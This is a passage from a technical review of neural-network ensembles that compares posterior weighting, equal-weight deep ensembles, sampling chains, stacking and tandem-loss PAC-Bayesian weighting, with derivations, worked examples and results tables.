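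At normal width, the mean network and the averaged predictions both had large barriers. As width grew, the mean network's barrier fell, as it had for ordinary networks, but the barrier of the averaged predictions stayed large. At the ends of the line, the two predictors had nearly the same accuracy. At the midpoint, sampling lowered accuracy by about 54 percentage points more than it did at the ends, at both 16 and 32 times normal width.

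The cause is the shrinking signal from the last subsection. Suppose that a layer of the mean network multiplies its input h by a matrix M. Sampling adds noise ε to the matrix, and the output becomes $Mh+\varepsilon h$, a signal plus an error. Let the two original networks have inputs $h_a$ and $h_b$ at right angles to each other, each with squared length H, and outputs $M_ah_a$ and $M_bh_b$, also at right angles, each with squared length Z. Let neither matrix respond to the other network's input, so that $M_ah_b=M_bh_a=0$. The gain of the layer, output over input in squared length, is Z/H at both ends. At the midpoint:

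1. The input is $\alpha(h_a+h_b)$ for some scale α, with squared length $2\alpha^2H$.
2. The matrix is $(M_a+M_b)/2$, so the output is $\frac{\alpha}{2}(M_ah_a+M_bh_b)$, with squared length $\alpha^2Z/2$.
3. The gain is $\frac{\alpha^2Z/2}{2\alpha^2H}=\frac14\cdot\frac ZH$.

The signal shrinks by one factor of two because each matrix uses only half of the input, and by another because averaging two outputs at right angles halves their squared length. The standard deviations are almost the same in both members and hence in their average, so the noise per unit of input stays constant and becomes four times as large relative to the signal. Enlarging the signal afterwards would enlarge the noise too.

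The measurements agree closely with this. The median increase in relative noise across the hidden layers was 2.75-fold at normal width, 3.94-fold at 16 times that width and 3.81-fold at 32 times. The factor from averaging the outputs was close to two at every width, while the other factor rose from 1.44 to about 1.9. So the mean networks can merge because each does not respond to the other's signals, but this also makes the merged network more sensitive to noise. Alignment avoids the problem by making the two networks' signals similar, which keeps the gain close to its original value.

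As a check, Ryum and Kang doubled the standard deviations at the ends of the line, which also makes the relative noise four times as large. At 32 times normal width, accuracy dropped about as much at the ends as at the midpoint. At 16 times normal width, the midpoint still lost 15 points more than the ends, so noise added layer by layer does not fully explain the loss at that width.

The repair is to shrink the standard deviations between the ends by the factor

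$$c(\tau)=1-2\tau(1-\tau)$$

which is 1 at both ends and ½ at the midpoint. Halving the standard deviations divides the squared noise by four and cancels the loss of gain. Under idealised assumptions like those above, Ryum and Kang prove that the relative noise then never exceeds its value at the ends. In the experiments the rescaling lowered the barrier for all three pairs at both large widths and removed most of it on average, although the mean network's barrier remained lower. Without fitted temperatures, the barrier fell from 1.66 to 0.90 nats at 16 times normal width and from 1.59 to 0.72 at 32 times.

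The two predictors also separated in networks with batch normalisation, up to eight times normal width, even though Ryum and Kang recomputed the statistics for each sampled network. The averaged predictions at the midpoint stayed near chance while the mean network improved. However, the analysis of the layers used only three pairs per width and one dataset, and the posteriors were unusual in that their standard deviations were almost uniform within each layer. In two control runs at 16 times normal width, these standard deviations were nearly identical to those that training on the prior's term alone, without any data, would have produced. If the posterior's standard deviations had instead been fitted to the data to reflect which parameters tolerate noise, the barrier might be smaller, or a different rescaling might be needed.

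## Weighting members by posterior probability

Most of the averages described so far gave every member the same weight. In Bayesian theory, the prior and the training data determine the weights, and under certain assumptions no other forecast does better on average. Real networks violate most of these assumptions to some degree, so the case for posterior weights depends on how much each violation matters.

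### Deriving the average

Suppose that a single setting θ of the parameters generated all the training labels and will also generate the next one. Summing over the possible settings gives

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta,D)\,p(\theta\mid x,D)\,d\theta=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The second step drops D from the first factor because, given θ, the training data provide no further information about the next label. It drops x from the second factor because an input without its label provides no evidence about θ. The result is the posterior-weighted average.

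The expected log loss of any other forecast q based on the same x and D exceeds that of the posterior-weighted average p by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is never negative. For example, suppose two candidate networks have equal prior probability, and the first assigns the training labels four times the probability that the second does. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2. If they predict class A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the posterior-weighted average is 0.78. Using only the first network adds 0.062 nats to the expected log loss, and using the equal-weight average, 0.6, adds 0.073.

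This guarantee holds on average over the truths that the prior allows. For a particular truth, a forecaster who happened to give it more weight beforehand does better.

### What fails without each premise

The optimality argument for posterior weighting requires the model class to contain the process that generated the data. If it doesn't, the class is misspecified. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) distinguishes three situations, of which the argument covers only the first: the true model is on the list of candidates, it exists but is not on the list, or nobody can write it down.

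A weaker guarantee survives in all three. For a finite list of candidates, let $\pi_k$ be the prior probability of candidate k. If the forecaster predicts the labels one after another and updates the weights each time, the total log loss is

$$-\ln\sum_k\pi_k\,p(D\mid\theta_k)\;\le\;-\ln p(D\mid\theta_k)+\ln\frac1{\pi_k}\quad\text{for every }k$$

The same bound held for sequence-level averaging of language models, with $\pi_k=1/M$. It holds without any assumption about the true distribution, but it compares the average only with single candidates, and a different combination of them may be far better.

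The prior has to be right too. Its influence on the estimate of a parameter fades as data accumulate, provided the data constrain that parameter. Its influence on the weights does not fade when the candidates are whole model classes, each with its own parameters. *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the weight of such a class is proportional to the probability of the data averaged over the class's entire prior, including the implausible parts. Suppose the data support values of some parameter near 0.3. Widening that parameter's uniform prior from (−1, 1) to (−10, 10) hardly changes the class's predictions but divides its weight by ten relative to a rival. Widening the priors of ten parameters this way divides the weight by ten billion. The post therefore recommends judging and averaging models by their predictions.

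The derivation holds for each input x separately, so new inputs can come from a different distribution than the training inputs, as long as the labels still follow the same rule. But far from the training data, the forecast depends mostly on the prior, so an error in the prior that was harmless on familiar inputs can make the forecast much worse.

The likelihood must also describe how the labels arose. A "cold" posterior is the ordinary posterior raised to a power above 1 and renormalised, which narrows it. Experimenters have often found that it predicts better than the ordinary one, though it could not do so on average if every premise held. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the effect to the choice of likelihood and to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. The posterior's width depends on how many independent observations a photograph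 and its mirror image count as, which is unclear.

### Sampled members and trained members

The posterior also has to be computable. People often confuse ensembles of posterior draws with ensembles whose members need posterior weights. Posterior draws should get equal weights, because more probable networks are already drawn more often. In the example above, ten draws would contain about eight copies of the first network and two of the second. Weighting these draws by posterior probability again would raise the first network's total weight from 0.8 to (8 × 0.8)/(8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or 0.94. This is the cold posterior with a power of 2, as if every training example had occurred twice.

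In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) give equal weight to every network from their sampling chains, each of which starts from a separately trained network. If the chains never cross between basins, a basin's share of the total weight depends on how many chains started there, not on its posterior probability. Equal weights are then correct within each basin, but the relative weight of different basins is only a guess.

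Networks from separate training runs are not posterior samples at all. To give such a member its posterior weight, one would need the posterior mass of the whole basin around it. The Laplace approximation estimates this by fitting a bell curve at the member's parameters $\theta_m$:

$$w_m\;\propto\;\frac{p(\theta_m)\,p(D\mid\theta_m)}{\sqrt{\det H_m}}$$

Here $H_m$ contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior. The numerator is the height of the peak, and one over the denominator is proportional to its volume. In a network with a million parameters, a basin that is 0.01% wider in every direction has $1.0001^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $e^{100}$, times the volume, and nobody can measure the widths that precisely.

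A bell curve may also be the wrong shape. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with more hidden units than they need. Such a network can split one ReLU unit into two copies, multiplying all the parameters of one copy by $\sqrt\rho$ and those of the other by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The copies contribute shares $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ of the original output, so the function stays the same. The sum of the squared parameters is also unchanged, so a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with equal variances gives every split the same probability. The posterior therefore has a flat ridge instead of a peak. The curvature along the ridge is zero, which makes the estimated volume infinite.

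A simple approach is to assume that all basins have equal weight. According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), this is reasonable if the peaks are sharp and equally high. The assumption fails if two runs end at the same peak, if the peaks differ much in posterior probability, or if a basin contains competing networks that fit only slightly worse than the one training finds.

### Why the weights concentrate

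Weighting a fixed list of networks by posterior probability usually puts nearly all the weight on one network. Let Δ be the difference between two members' mean log-likelihood per training example, and n the number of training examples. With equal prior probabilities, the posterior odds between them are $e^{n\Delta}$. For Δ = 0.001, or about 0.1% more probability on the typical label, the odds grow with n as follows:

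| Training examples | Posterior odds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 50,000 | $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 |

A trained network's likelihood is computed on the examples used to train it, which for CIFAR-10 are 50,000 images. A slightly longer training run can gain 0.001 by fitting the training labels more closely, without predicting new examples any better.

The odds can be extreme even when the evidence is weak. Suppose the difference in log probability between two fixed members has a standard deviation of 0.2 across examples. Over 50,000 examples, the total gap of 50 then has a standard error of $0.2\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 45, so the other member could easily score higher on a new dataset of the same size. If one member were exactly right and the other nearly so, a mean gap of 0.001 per example would imply a standard deviation of only about $\sqrt{2\times0.001}$,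 or 0.045. The standard error would then be 10, and a gap of 50 would be strong evidence. Odds of $e^{50}$ are therefore justified only on the assumption that one of the two members is exactly right.

Sheinkman and Wade tested a variant that replaces the training likelihood with a leave-one-out estimate, the probability of each label given all the other examples. The weights are still exponentials of a sum over the data, so they still concentrate. The test combined ten variational approximations of a small network, fitted to a synthetic curve from different starts. The weighted average was less accurate than the equal-weight one on inputs outside the training range, and it lost nearly all the uncertainty. This is only one curve, but the failure is what we would expect from concentrated weights.

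### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The posterior over a continuous range of parameters also concentrates as the number of examples n grows. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, it approaches a bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance $I^{-1}/n$. The Fisher information I measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood of one example curves around its peak. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.049 after 100 flips and 0.0049 after 10,000. Draws from a posterior this narrow make almost identical predictions, so their average is nearly the same as one model's prediction. If the class is misspecified, that model is the one in the class closest to the truth, even if some mixture of models would be closer.

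Hauptvogel and Igel list the conditions. The model must be smooth, its parameters must lie in a bounded and closed set, I must be invertible, different parameters must give different predictions, and the prior must have a continuous, positive density near the best parameters. Neural networks violate several of these. Kobialka and colleagues give a simple example with M hidden units, $f(x)=x\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. Enough data determine the slope β of this function almost exactly, but the posterior over the parameters stays wide. Each parameter still has a posterior mean of zero and nearly its prior variance, and the data's only visible effect is a covariance of β/M between the two parameters of each unit, which is 0.01 for β = 1 and M = 100.

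The theorem's bell curve does not apply to networks, but its conclusion about predictions may still hold. Watanabe's gap between a fresh draw and the posterior-weighted average also shrinks in proportion to 1/n for singular models. This result requires a network of fixed size and a great deal of data. When a network has more parameters than examples, many distinct functions can keep substantial posterior probability. Hauptvogel and Igel concede that the large-data limit may matter little for large networks, but they expect posterior samples to be rather similar even with finite data.

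### Doubt about one model, or a search for the best combination

Concentrating the weight on one member is right if exactly one member generated the data and the aim is to identify it. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls this "soft model selection". He was responding to Pedro Domingos, who had found Bayesian averaging the worst of several combination methods on benchmark data.

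Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a candidate rule. An equal vote among the three is always right. But as training data accumulate, posterior weighting shifts weight towards whichever circle happens to fit slightly better, and test accuracy falls.

Posterior weighting can put almost all the weight on one member even when that member is only slightly better than the others. Suppose that three members have error rates of 20%, 20% and 19.99%, that each gives 80% probability to its own answer, and that no two err on the same input, so a majority vote is always right. Each extra error lowers a member's log likelihood by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the best member gains an average of 0.00014 nats per example over each of the others. After a million examples, the expected log odds in its favor are about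 139. Posterior weighting then relies almost entirely on that member and is wrong on about a fifth of all inputs, because the weights depend on how well each member predicts by itself and not on whether its errors coincide with those of the others.

Minka's remedy is to apply Bayes' theorem to combinations of members. If the candidates are all the possible weightings of the three circles, the posterior concentrates on good weightings, and more data help. Hauptvogel and Igel note that for neural networks, the full approach needs a joint posterior over the parameters of all M networks and the weights used to combine them, which takes too much computation in larger settings.

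### The equal-weight ensemble as approximate Bayes

An ordinary deep ensemble avoids this concentration by fixing the weights at 1/M. Researchers disagree about whether that makes it an alternative to Bayesian averaging or a version of it. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that it is a version. They treat prediction as numerical integration over millions of dimensions, with computing limits that allow perhaps 10 to 100 networks. With so few, the networks need to come from regions with a lot of posterior mass and make different predictions. Separate training runs produce such networks. Random posterior samples might be worse, since a small set of them can contain near-duplicates.

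They support this with comparisons against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to make long moves through parameter space and is commonly treated as the reference for the true posterior. In a small regression problem, adding trained networks brought the average steadily closer to the reference, while adding samples from a one-basin variational approximation barely changed the distance. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the predictions of deep ensembles were much closer to the reference than those of a variational approximation, and about as close as those of sampling chains that need less compute.

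*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) correctly notes that a deep ensemble does not converge to the true posterior however many members it has, because training always ends near a peak. Wilson and Izmailov answer that the Laplace approximation and most variational methods don't converge to it either, yet everyone calls them Bayesian. That seems a fair reply on whether to call ensembles Bayesian. Their defence of equal weights is weaker. They expect the posterior weights to be nearly equal because the trained networks have very similar losses and the loss surface around each is similar, but a loss gap of just 0.001 per example means odds of $e^{50}$. Equal weights may well predict better than the true posterior weights, but that is a different justification.

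They also reply to Minka that a deep ensemble does not enrich the set of hypotheses and collapses to one model as data accumulate, just as the posterior does. This holds if every training run learns the same function given enough data, but not for a fixed set of members with different errors, such as the three circles, where an equal vote never collapses to one member. The networks that Fort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 still disagreed on many test images, so at that scale the ensemble combines different functions.

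### The equal-weight ensemble as exact Bayes

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues go further and prove that a deep ensemble can be exactly Bayesian, provided that the prior comes from the data. Learning a prior from the data is called empirical Bayes. Their proposition concerns a prior π and an approximate posterior q that jointly maximise the usual objective of variational inference:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q,\pi)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[\ln p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

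It has three assumptions.

1. The likelihood reaches a maximum, which is positive, on some set of parameters Θ*.
2. The prior may be any distribution at all.
3. The family of approximate posteriors is rich enough to include the exact posterior for every prior that maximises the probability of the data.

Then q and π maximise the objective if and only if q lies entirely on Θ* and π equals q. The first term is at most the log of the maximum likelihood, and it reaches that value exactly when every parameter setting under q has maximum likelihood. The second term subtracts the divergence, which is zero exactly when π equals q.

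Suppose M training runs each reach a point in Θ*, and the prior puts probability 1/M on each point. All M points have the same likelihood, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior probability of each is also 1/M, and the equal-weight ensemble is the exact posterior-weighted average. Earlier work by Wild and others concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian without joint training and an explicit reward for diversity, but it held the prior fixed, so the two results are compatible.

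This prior is a set of point masses. It rules out every network except the M that training happened to find, and updating it on the data changes nothing. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strong, and suggest that a prior with mass around Θ* instead of exactly on it might give better uncertainty estimates.

The result also doesn't single out equal weights. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on three points in Θ* satisfy the proposition just as well, and so does putting all the weight on a single network. The paper notes that infinitely many priors are optimal and that the proposition gives no way to choose among them. Real networks also don't reach the maximum exactly. If one member's mean log-likelihood is 0.001 higher than the others', the posterior under the 1/M prior again gives it odds of $e^{50}$ over each of them on a training set of 50,000. For classifiers,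 the maximum may not exist unless the parameters are bounded, because enlarging the logits of a network that gets every training label right always raises the likelihood. The proposition is correct, but it gives little reason to expect an ensemble to predict well.

### Adding detail around each member

If deep ensembles approximate the posterior, a better approximation might predict better. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* by replacing each trained network with a small distribution around it. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and design, using datasets of photographs, film reviews and molecules. Around each network they fitted one of three distributions: SWAG, a Laplace approximation for the last layer, or a more flexible version of that approximation called a normalising flow. Each ensemble had up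 to 20 equally weighted members and used 200 sampled networks in total. The table gives the average rank among five methods by log loss on ordinary test data, where 1 is best.

| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Parameter averages along each run (SWA) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
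| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with normalising flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

A single network benefits a lot from the extra detail. In ensembles of ten or more, plain trained networks do best on average, although a few of the Bayesian ensembles were marginally better on the molecular data. More samples would not have changed this, because the scores had levelled off by 200 samples. Unequal weights did not help either. Jordahn and colleagues fitted weights on validation data for the two CIFAR datasets, and the weights came out almost exactly uniform. Shrinking the distributions towards their centres improved the log loss in nearly every case on those datasets.

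The ranking differed on unfamiliar data, where the Bayesian ensembles were better at every ensemble size at telling inputs from another dataset apart from familiar ones. With ten or more members, though, the advantage was very small and came with worse predictions on familiar data.

These results don't show that the true posterior predicts badly, because two of the approximations cover only the last layer and SWAG assumes a Gaussian posterior. Jordahn and colleagues also tuned each distribution for a single network. Members that are well calibrated alone can become underconfident when averaged, which might explain why less spread helped. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) also found no benefit from averaging over a variational approximation around one solution. Across 170 tabular classification datasets, the smallest model had an accuracy of 80.7%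 both when averaging 64 sampled networks and when using the posterior-mean network, with log losses of 0.449 and 0.446 respectively.

### Long sampling chains

A sampling chain does not assume a bell curve. The most ambitious attempt, in 2021, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR for tens of millions of passes through the data. In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022) compared three of those chains with ensembles of 50 trained networks of the same design. They also tuned a dropout ensemble to match the chains.

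| Test images | | Sampling chains | Deep ensemble | Dropout ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.7% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| | Log loss | 0.307 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Accuracy | 71.1% | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| | Log loss | 0.879 | 0.647 | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 67.4% | 62.8% | 68.5% |
| | Log loss | 1.205 | 1.477 | 1.167 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | Accuracy | 42.1% | 49.3% | 48.4% |
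| | Log loss | 2.610 | 2.067 | 2.115 |

On clean images the chains beat the deep ensemble, which counts against the idea that posterior samples are too alike to be useful. On images corrupted by noise or blur, for example, the chains did much worse. The dropout ensemble's predictions were closer to the chains' than the deep ensemble's were, and it shared the gain on clean images and part of the loss on corrupted ones.

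A wrong prior can produce this pattern. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the parameters that multiply it don't affect how well the network fits the training labels. Their posterior therefore equals their prior, and every sampled network has random values for them. When a test image has noise in that corner, these parameters add random amounts to the network's internal signals. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls them towards zero, where they do no harm. The random values would be reasonable to a Bayesian who really believed the prior, but nobody chose it as a belief about corrupted photographs.

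Even a long chain may not represent the posterior well. Sheinkman and Wade ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks fitted to a synthetic curve. The sampler's mean predictions were usually more accurate than those of a variational approximation, but its intervals were too narrow, and outside the training range they almost never contained the true values. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains failed to move between separate regions of the posterior.

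Newer samplers start from trained networks, so they avoid a long search for a good region. Sommer and colleagues train K networks, run a chain of 60,000 steps from each, discard the first 50,000 steps and keep 100 or 1,000 networks per chain. The table compares equal-weight averages over these samples with deep ensembles. The first three rows come from their experiments, and the last two come from larger experiments with a related sampler, reported by Sommer and Rügamer.

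| Data and network | Log loss, deep ensemble | Log loss, samples | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Accuracy, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, 7,452 parameters | 0.486 | 0.430 | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Clothing images, 61,706 parameters | 0.227 | 0.216 | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Film reviews, 68,448 parameters | 0.544 | 0.544 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 11.2 million parameters | 0.30 | 0.26 | 90% | 91% |
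| Ten ImageNet classes, 22 million parameters | 0.99 | 0.77 | 77% | 77% |

Sampling lowers the log loss in four of the five comparisons, while accuracy changes little except in the smallest network. The results for single chains are mixed evidence for the claim that samples from one basin add almost nothing. In the larger clothing network, a single chain had a log loss of 0.225, as good as the deep ensemble's. In the smaller clothing network, a single chain had a log loss of 0.684, far worse than the ensemble's 0.486.

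Sommer and Rügamer take such results as evidence that sampling is about to replace optimisation-based methods, since running a chain from a good starting point now takes about as long as the initial training. In one small regression problem, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match a single chain and took longer to train. However, that chain produced 1,000 networks, and each prediction has to run all of them unless they are compressed into fewer. Sommer and Rügamer name this compression as a main open problem. The image classifiers are also weaker than usual. Jordan's single networks averaged 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above both the deep ensemble and the samples in the table, so it is uncertain whether sampling would keep its advantage with the best ordinary training.

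## Weights fitted to how well the ensemble predicts

Posterior weights depend on how well each member explains the training data by itself. A more direct approach is to choose the weights that make the combined prediction score best on data the members haven't seen. A member's weight then depends on what it adds to the others. A weak member can get a large weight if it is right where the strong ones are wrong. If two members make the same predictions, one of them can get zero weight even if it is strong.

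### Stacking

Stacking treats the weights as the solution to an optimisation problem. Wolpert and Breiman developed it in the 1990s for predictions of a single number, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole predictive distributions. With n held-out examples and log loss, the problem is

$$\min_{w}\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_m w_m\,p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_m)\qquad\text{with } w_m\ge0,\;\sum_m w_m=1$$

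The function is convex, so an ordinary search finds the best weights. The examples have to be held out because a member that had memorised its training labels would score perfectly on the training data. If the models are quick to fit, one can use all the data by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts, refits each model without each part in turn, and scores it on the part left out.

One example is a two-class problem with 100 held-out examples, where every member gives 90% probability to the class it predicts. Members 1 and 2 are accurate but make exactly the same mistakes. Member 3 is less accurate, and its errors are independent of theirs.

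| Examples | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right |
| 15 | wrong | right |
| 20 | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong |

Let a be the total weight of members 1 and 2. The average gives the true class a probability of 0.9 − 0.8a on the 15 examples and 0.1 + 0.8a on the 20, and a does not affect the other 65. These two probabilities sum to 1, so the log loss is lowest when their ratio is 15 to 20. That gives a = 0.59 and leaves 0.41 for the weaker member. If members 1 and 2 split a equally, each has a weight of 0.295.

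| Prediction | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Member 1 or 2 alone | 0.545 |
| Member 3 alone | 0.655 |
| Equal weights | 0.420 |
| Stacking | 0.417 |

Weighting the members by the probability they give to these 100 labels would almost eliminate member 3. It makes five more mistakes than member 1, and each extra mistake divides its likelihood by 9, so the odds favor member 1 by 9⁵, or 59,049, to 1. Stacking keeps member 3 because the average needs it on 15 examples.

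Stacking hardly improves on equal weights here, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Members 1 and 2 still outweigh member 3 whenever they disagree with it, so none of the answers change and accuracy stays at 80%. The small gain comes entirely from lower confidence on the disputed examples.

Stacking determines only the total weight of members 1 and 2, so adding more copies of member 1 leaves the stacked prediction unchanged. Yao and colleagues test how copies affect posterior weighting, using data from a bell curve with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. Their candidates are eight bell curves of the same width with means 1 to 8. With 15 data points, adding copies of the candidate with mean 4 makes the posterior-weighted average predict worse by pulling it towards that candidate. With the original eight candidates and more data, posterior weighting settles on the curve with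 mean 3, while stacking keeps a mixture and predicts better except in very small samples.

### Stacking with little data

Fitted weights can also overfit. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, leave-one-out estimates of predictive accuracy were poor when there were fewer than about five examples per parameter, which made the stacking weights unstable. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a remedy that starts by estimating each model's optimism, which is how much lower its total log loss is on its training data than on new data. The starting weights are proportional to $e^{-\text{optimism}}$, and the final weights minimise the sum of the weighted average's total log loss on the training data and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting weights.

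Vassend combined six kinds of model, from logistic regression to random forests, on twelve tabular datasets. The table shows the log loss for three ways of choosing the weights. "Exponential weights" are proportional to the exponential of each model's estimated total log score, much like posterior weights.

| | Smallest dataset (65 examples) | Largest dataset (30,161) | Mean of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
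| Exponential weights | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| Stacking | 0.287 | 0.321 | 0.341 |
| Vassend's method | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.337 |

Stacking does worse than exponential weights on the two smallest datasets and much better on the largest. A more flexible combiner can be far riskier. On the smallest dataset, a logistic regression on the six models' predictions had a log loss of 0.705, but on the largest, a boosted-tree combiner had the lowest loss of all, 0.312.

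### The chance that two members err together

For a majority vote, the relevant interaction between members is whether they make the same mistakes. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, measure this with the tandem loss, the probability that two members are both wrong on the same input. They use it to derive an upper bound on the vote's error.

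1. Let Z be the total weight of the members that are wrong on some input. If the vote is wrong, Z is at least ½.
2. When Z is at least ½, 4Z² is at least 1. The vote's error rate is therefore at most four times the mean of Z² over inputs.
3. Z² is the probability that two members, drawn independently according to the weights, are both wrong on that input. Its mean over inputs is the average tandem loss.

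In symbols, with $T_{mk}$ for the tandem loss of members m and k,

$$P(\text{vote wrong})\;\le\;4\sum_m\sum_k w_m w_k\,T_{mk}$$

Using 2Z instead of 4Z² in the second step gives the older bound, which is twice the error of a fresh draw and depends only on the members' separate error rates. Suppose ten equally weighted members are each wrong on a different tenth of the inputs. The vote is then never wrong, and the older bound is 20%, while the tandem-loss bound is 4%. If all ten are wrong on the same tenth, the vote's error is 10%, the older bound is still 20%, and the tandem-loss bound rises to 40%.

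In problems with two classes, the average tandem loss equals the members' mean error minus half the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree. Diversity helps because, for a given mean error, members that disagree more share fewer mistakes. Unlabelled data is also useful, since measuring disagreement requires no labels.

In the three-member example, minimising the average tandem loss gives members 1 and 2 a total weight of 0.57, close to the 0.59 from stacking. But the resulting upper limit on the error is 54%, while the true error is 20%. Putting all the weight on member 1 and using the members' separate errors gives a lower limit of 40%. So minimising the tandem loss can give good weights even when it gives a poor estimate of the error.

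### A guarantee from a finite sample

Nobody knows the true tandem losses, so one estimates them on n held-out examples. The PAC-Bayesian bound of Masegosa and colleagues accounts for the error in that estimate. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all weights w and all λ between 0 and 2 at once:

$$P(\text{vote wrong})\le4\left(\frac{\hat T(w)}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)\,n}\right)$$

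- $\hat T(w)$ is the average tandem loss measured on the held-out examples.
- π is a set of prior weights that someone fixes before seeing those examples, usually 1/M each. The divergence from π is the price of fitting: it is zero for equal weights and at most ln M. The factor of 2 appears because the tandem loss involves two draws.
- $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ is the price of certainty, and it increases as δ gets smaller.
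- λ balances the two fractions. A small λ inflates the measured loss less but increases the second term.

For example, with 5,000 held-out examples, equal weights, a measured tandem loss of 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 0.24 and the bound is 21%. Four times the measured loss is 16%, and the correction for the finite sample adds the other 5 points.

The bound holds for all weights at once, so it remains a guarantee for weights chosen to minimise it. The search for these weights alternates between computing the best λ for the current weights and adjusting the weights by gradient descent. It takes very little time because there are only M weights to adjust.

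The same search with a bound on separate errors leads back to a single member. Without the divergence term, the bound is a weighted mean of the members' error rates, and putting all the weight on the lowest one minimises it. With that term, the best weights are

$$w_m\propto\pi_m\,e^{-\lambda n\hat L_m}$$

where $\hat L_m$ is member m's measured error rate. For n = 5,000 and λ = 0.2, a difference of one percentage point in error gives odds of $e^{10}$, or 22,000 to 1. The weights concentrate just as posterior weights do, and for the same reason.

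Masegosa and colleagues tested both searches on random forests of 100 decision trees. Minimising the bound on separate errors put nearly all the weight on a few trees and clearly raised the test error on every dataset. Minimising the tandem bound left the test error about the same and sometimes lowered it. For equally weighted forests, however, the tandem bound gave the tightest guarantee on only 5 of 16 datasets, and the bound on separate errors was tighter in most cases.

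### Fitted weights for deep ensembles

Hauptvogel and Igel applied the tandem bound to deep networks on four datasets: IMDb film reviews, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EyePACS, a collection of retina photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained 30 networks per design on the CIFAR datasets, 50 on IMDb and 10 on EyePACS, and drew five ensembles from each set of networks. To keep the full training set for the networks, they fitted the weights on one half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves.

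The table gives accuracies for ensembles of final networks, with the number of members in brackets. The equal-weight and fitted ensembles are the same size. The Bayesian results are taken from other papers.

| Data and network | Best single network | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Published Bayesian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, CNN-LSTM | 85.3% | 87.1% (40) | 87.2% | 87.0% (7) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 91.8% | 93.8% (24) | 93.8% | 93.6% (27) |
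| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.3% | 95.6% (20) | 95.6% | 95.5% (10) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.1% | 96.7% (24) | 96.7% | 96.7% (10) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 74.5% | 79.4% (24) | 79.3% | 78.1% (10) |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 79.8% | 83.0% (24) | 83.0% | 82.8% (10) |
| EyePACS, ResNet50 | 89.5% | 91.0% (8) | 91.0% | 90.9% (5) |

Fitting the weights changes accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, as expected when members differ only in their random seeds. Such members have similar error rates, and every pair shares a similar number of mistakes, so no member should get much more weight than another. Jordahn and colleagues got almost uniform weights on the CIFAR datasets, presumably for the same reason.

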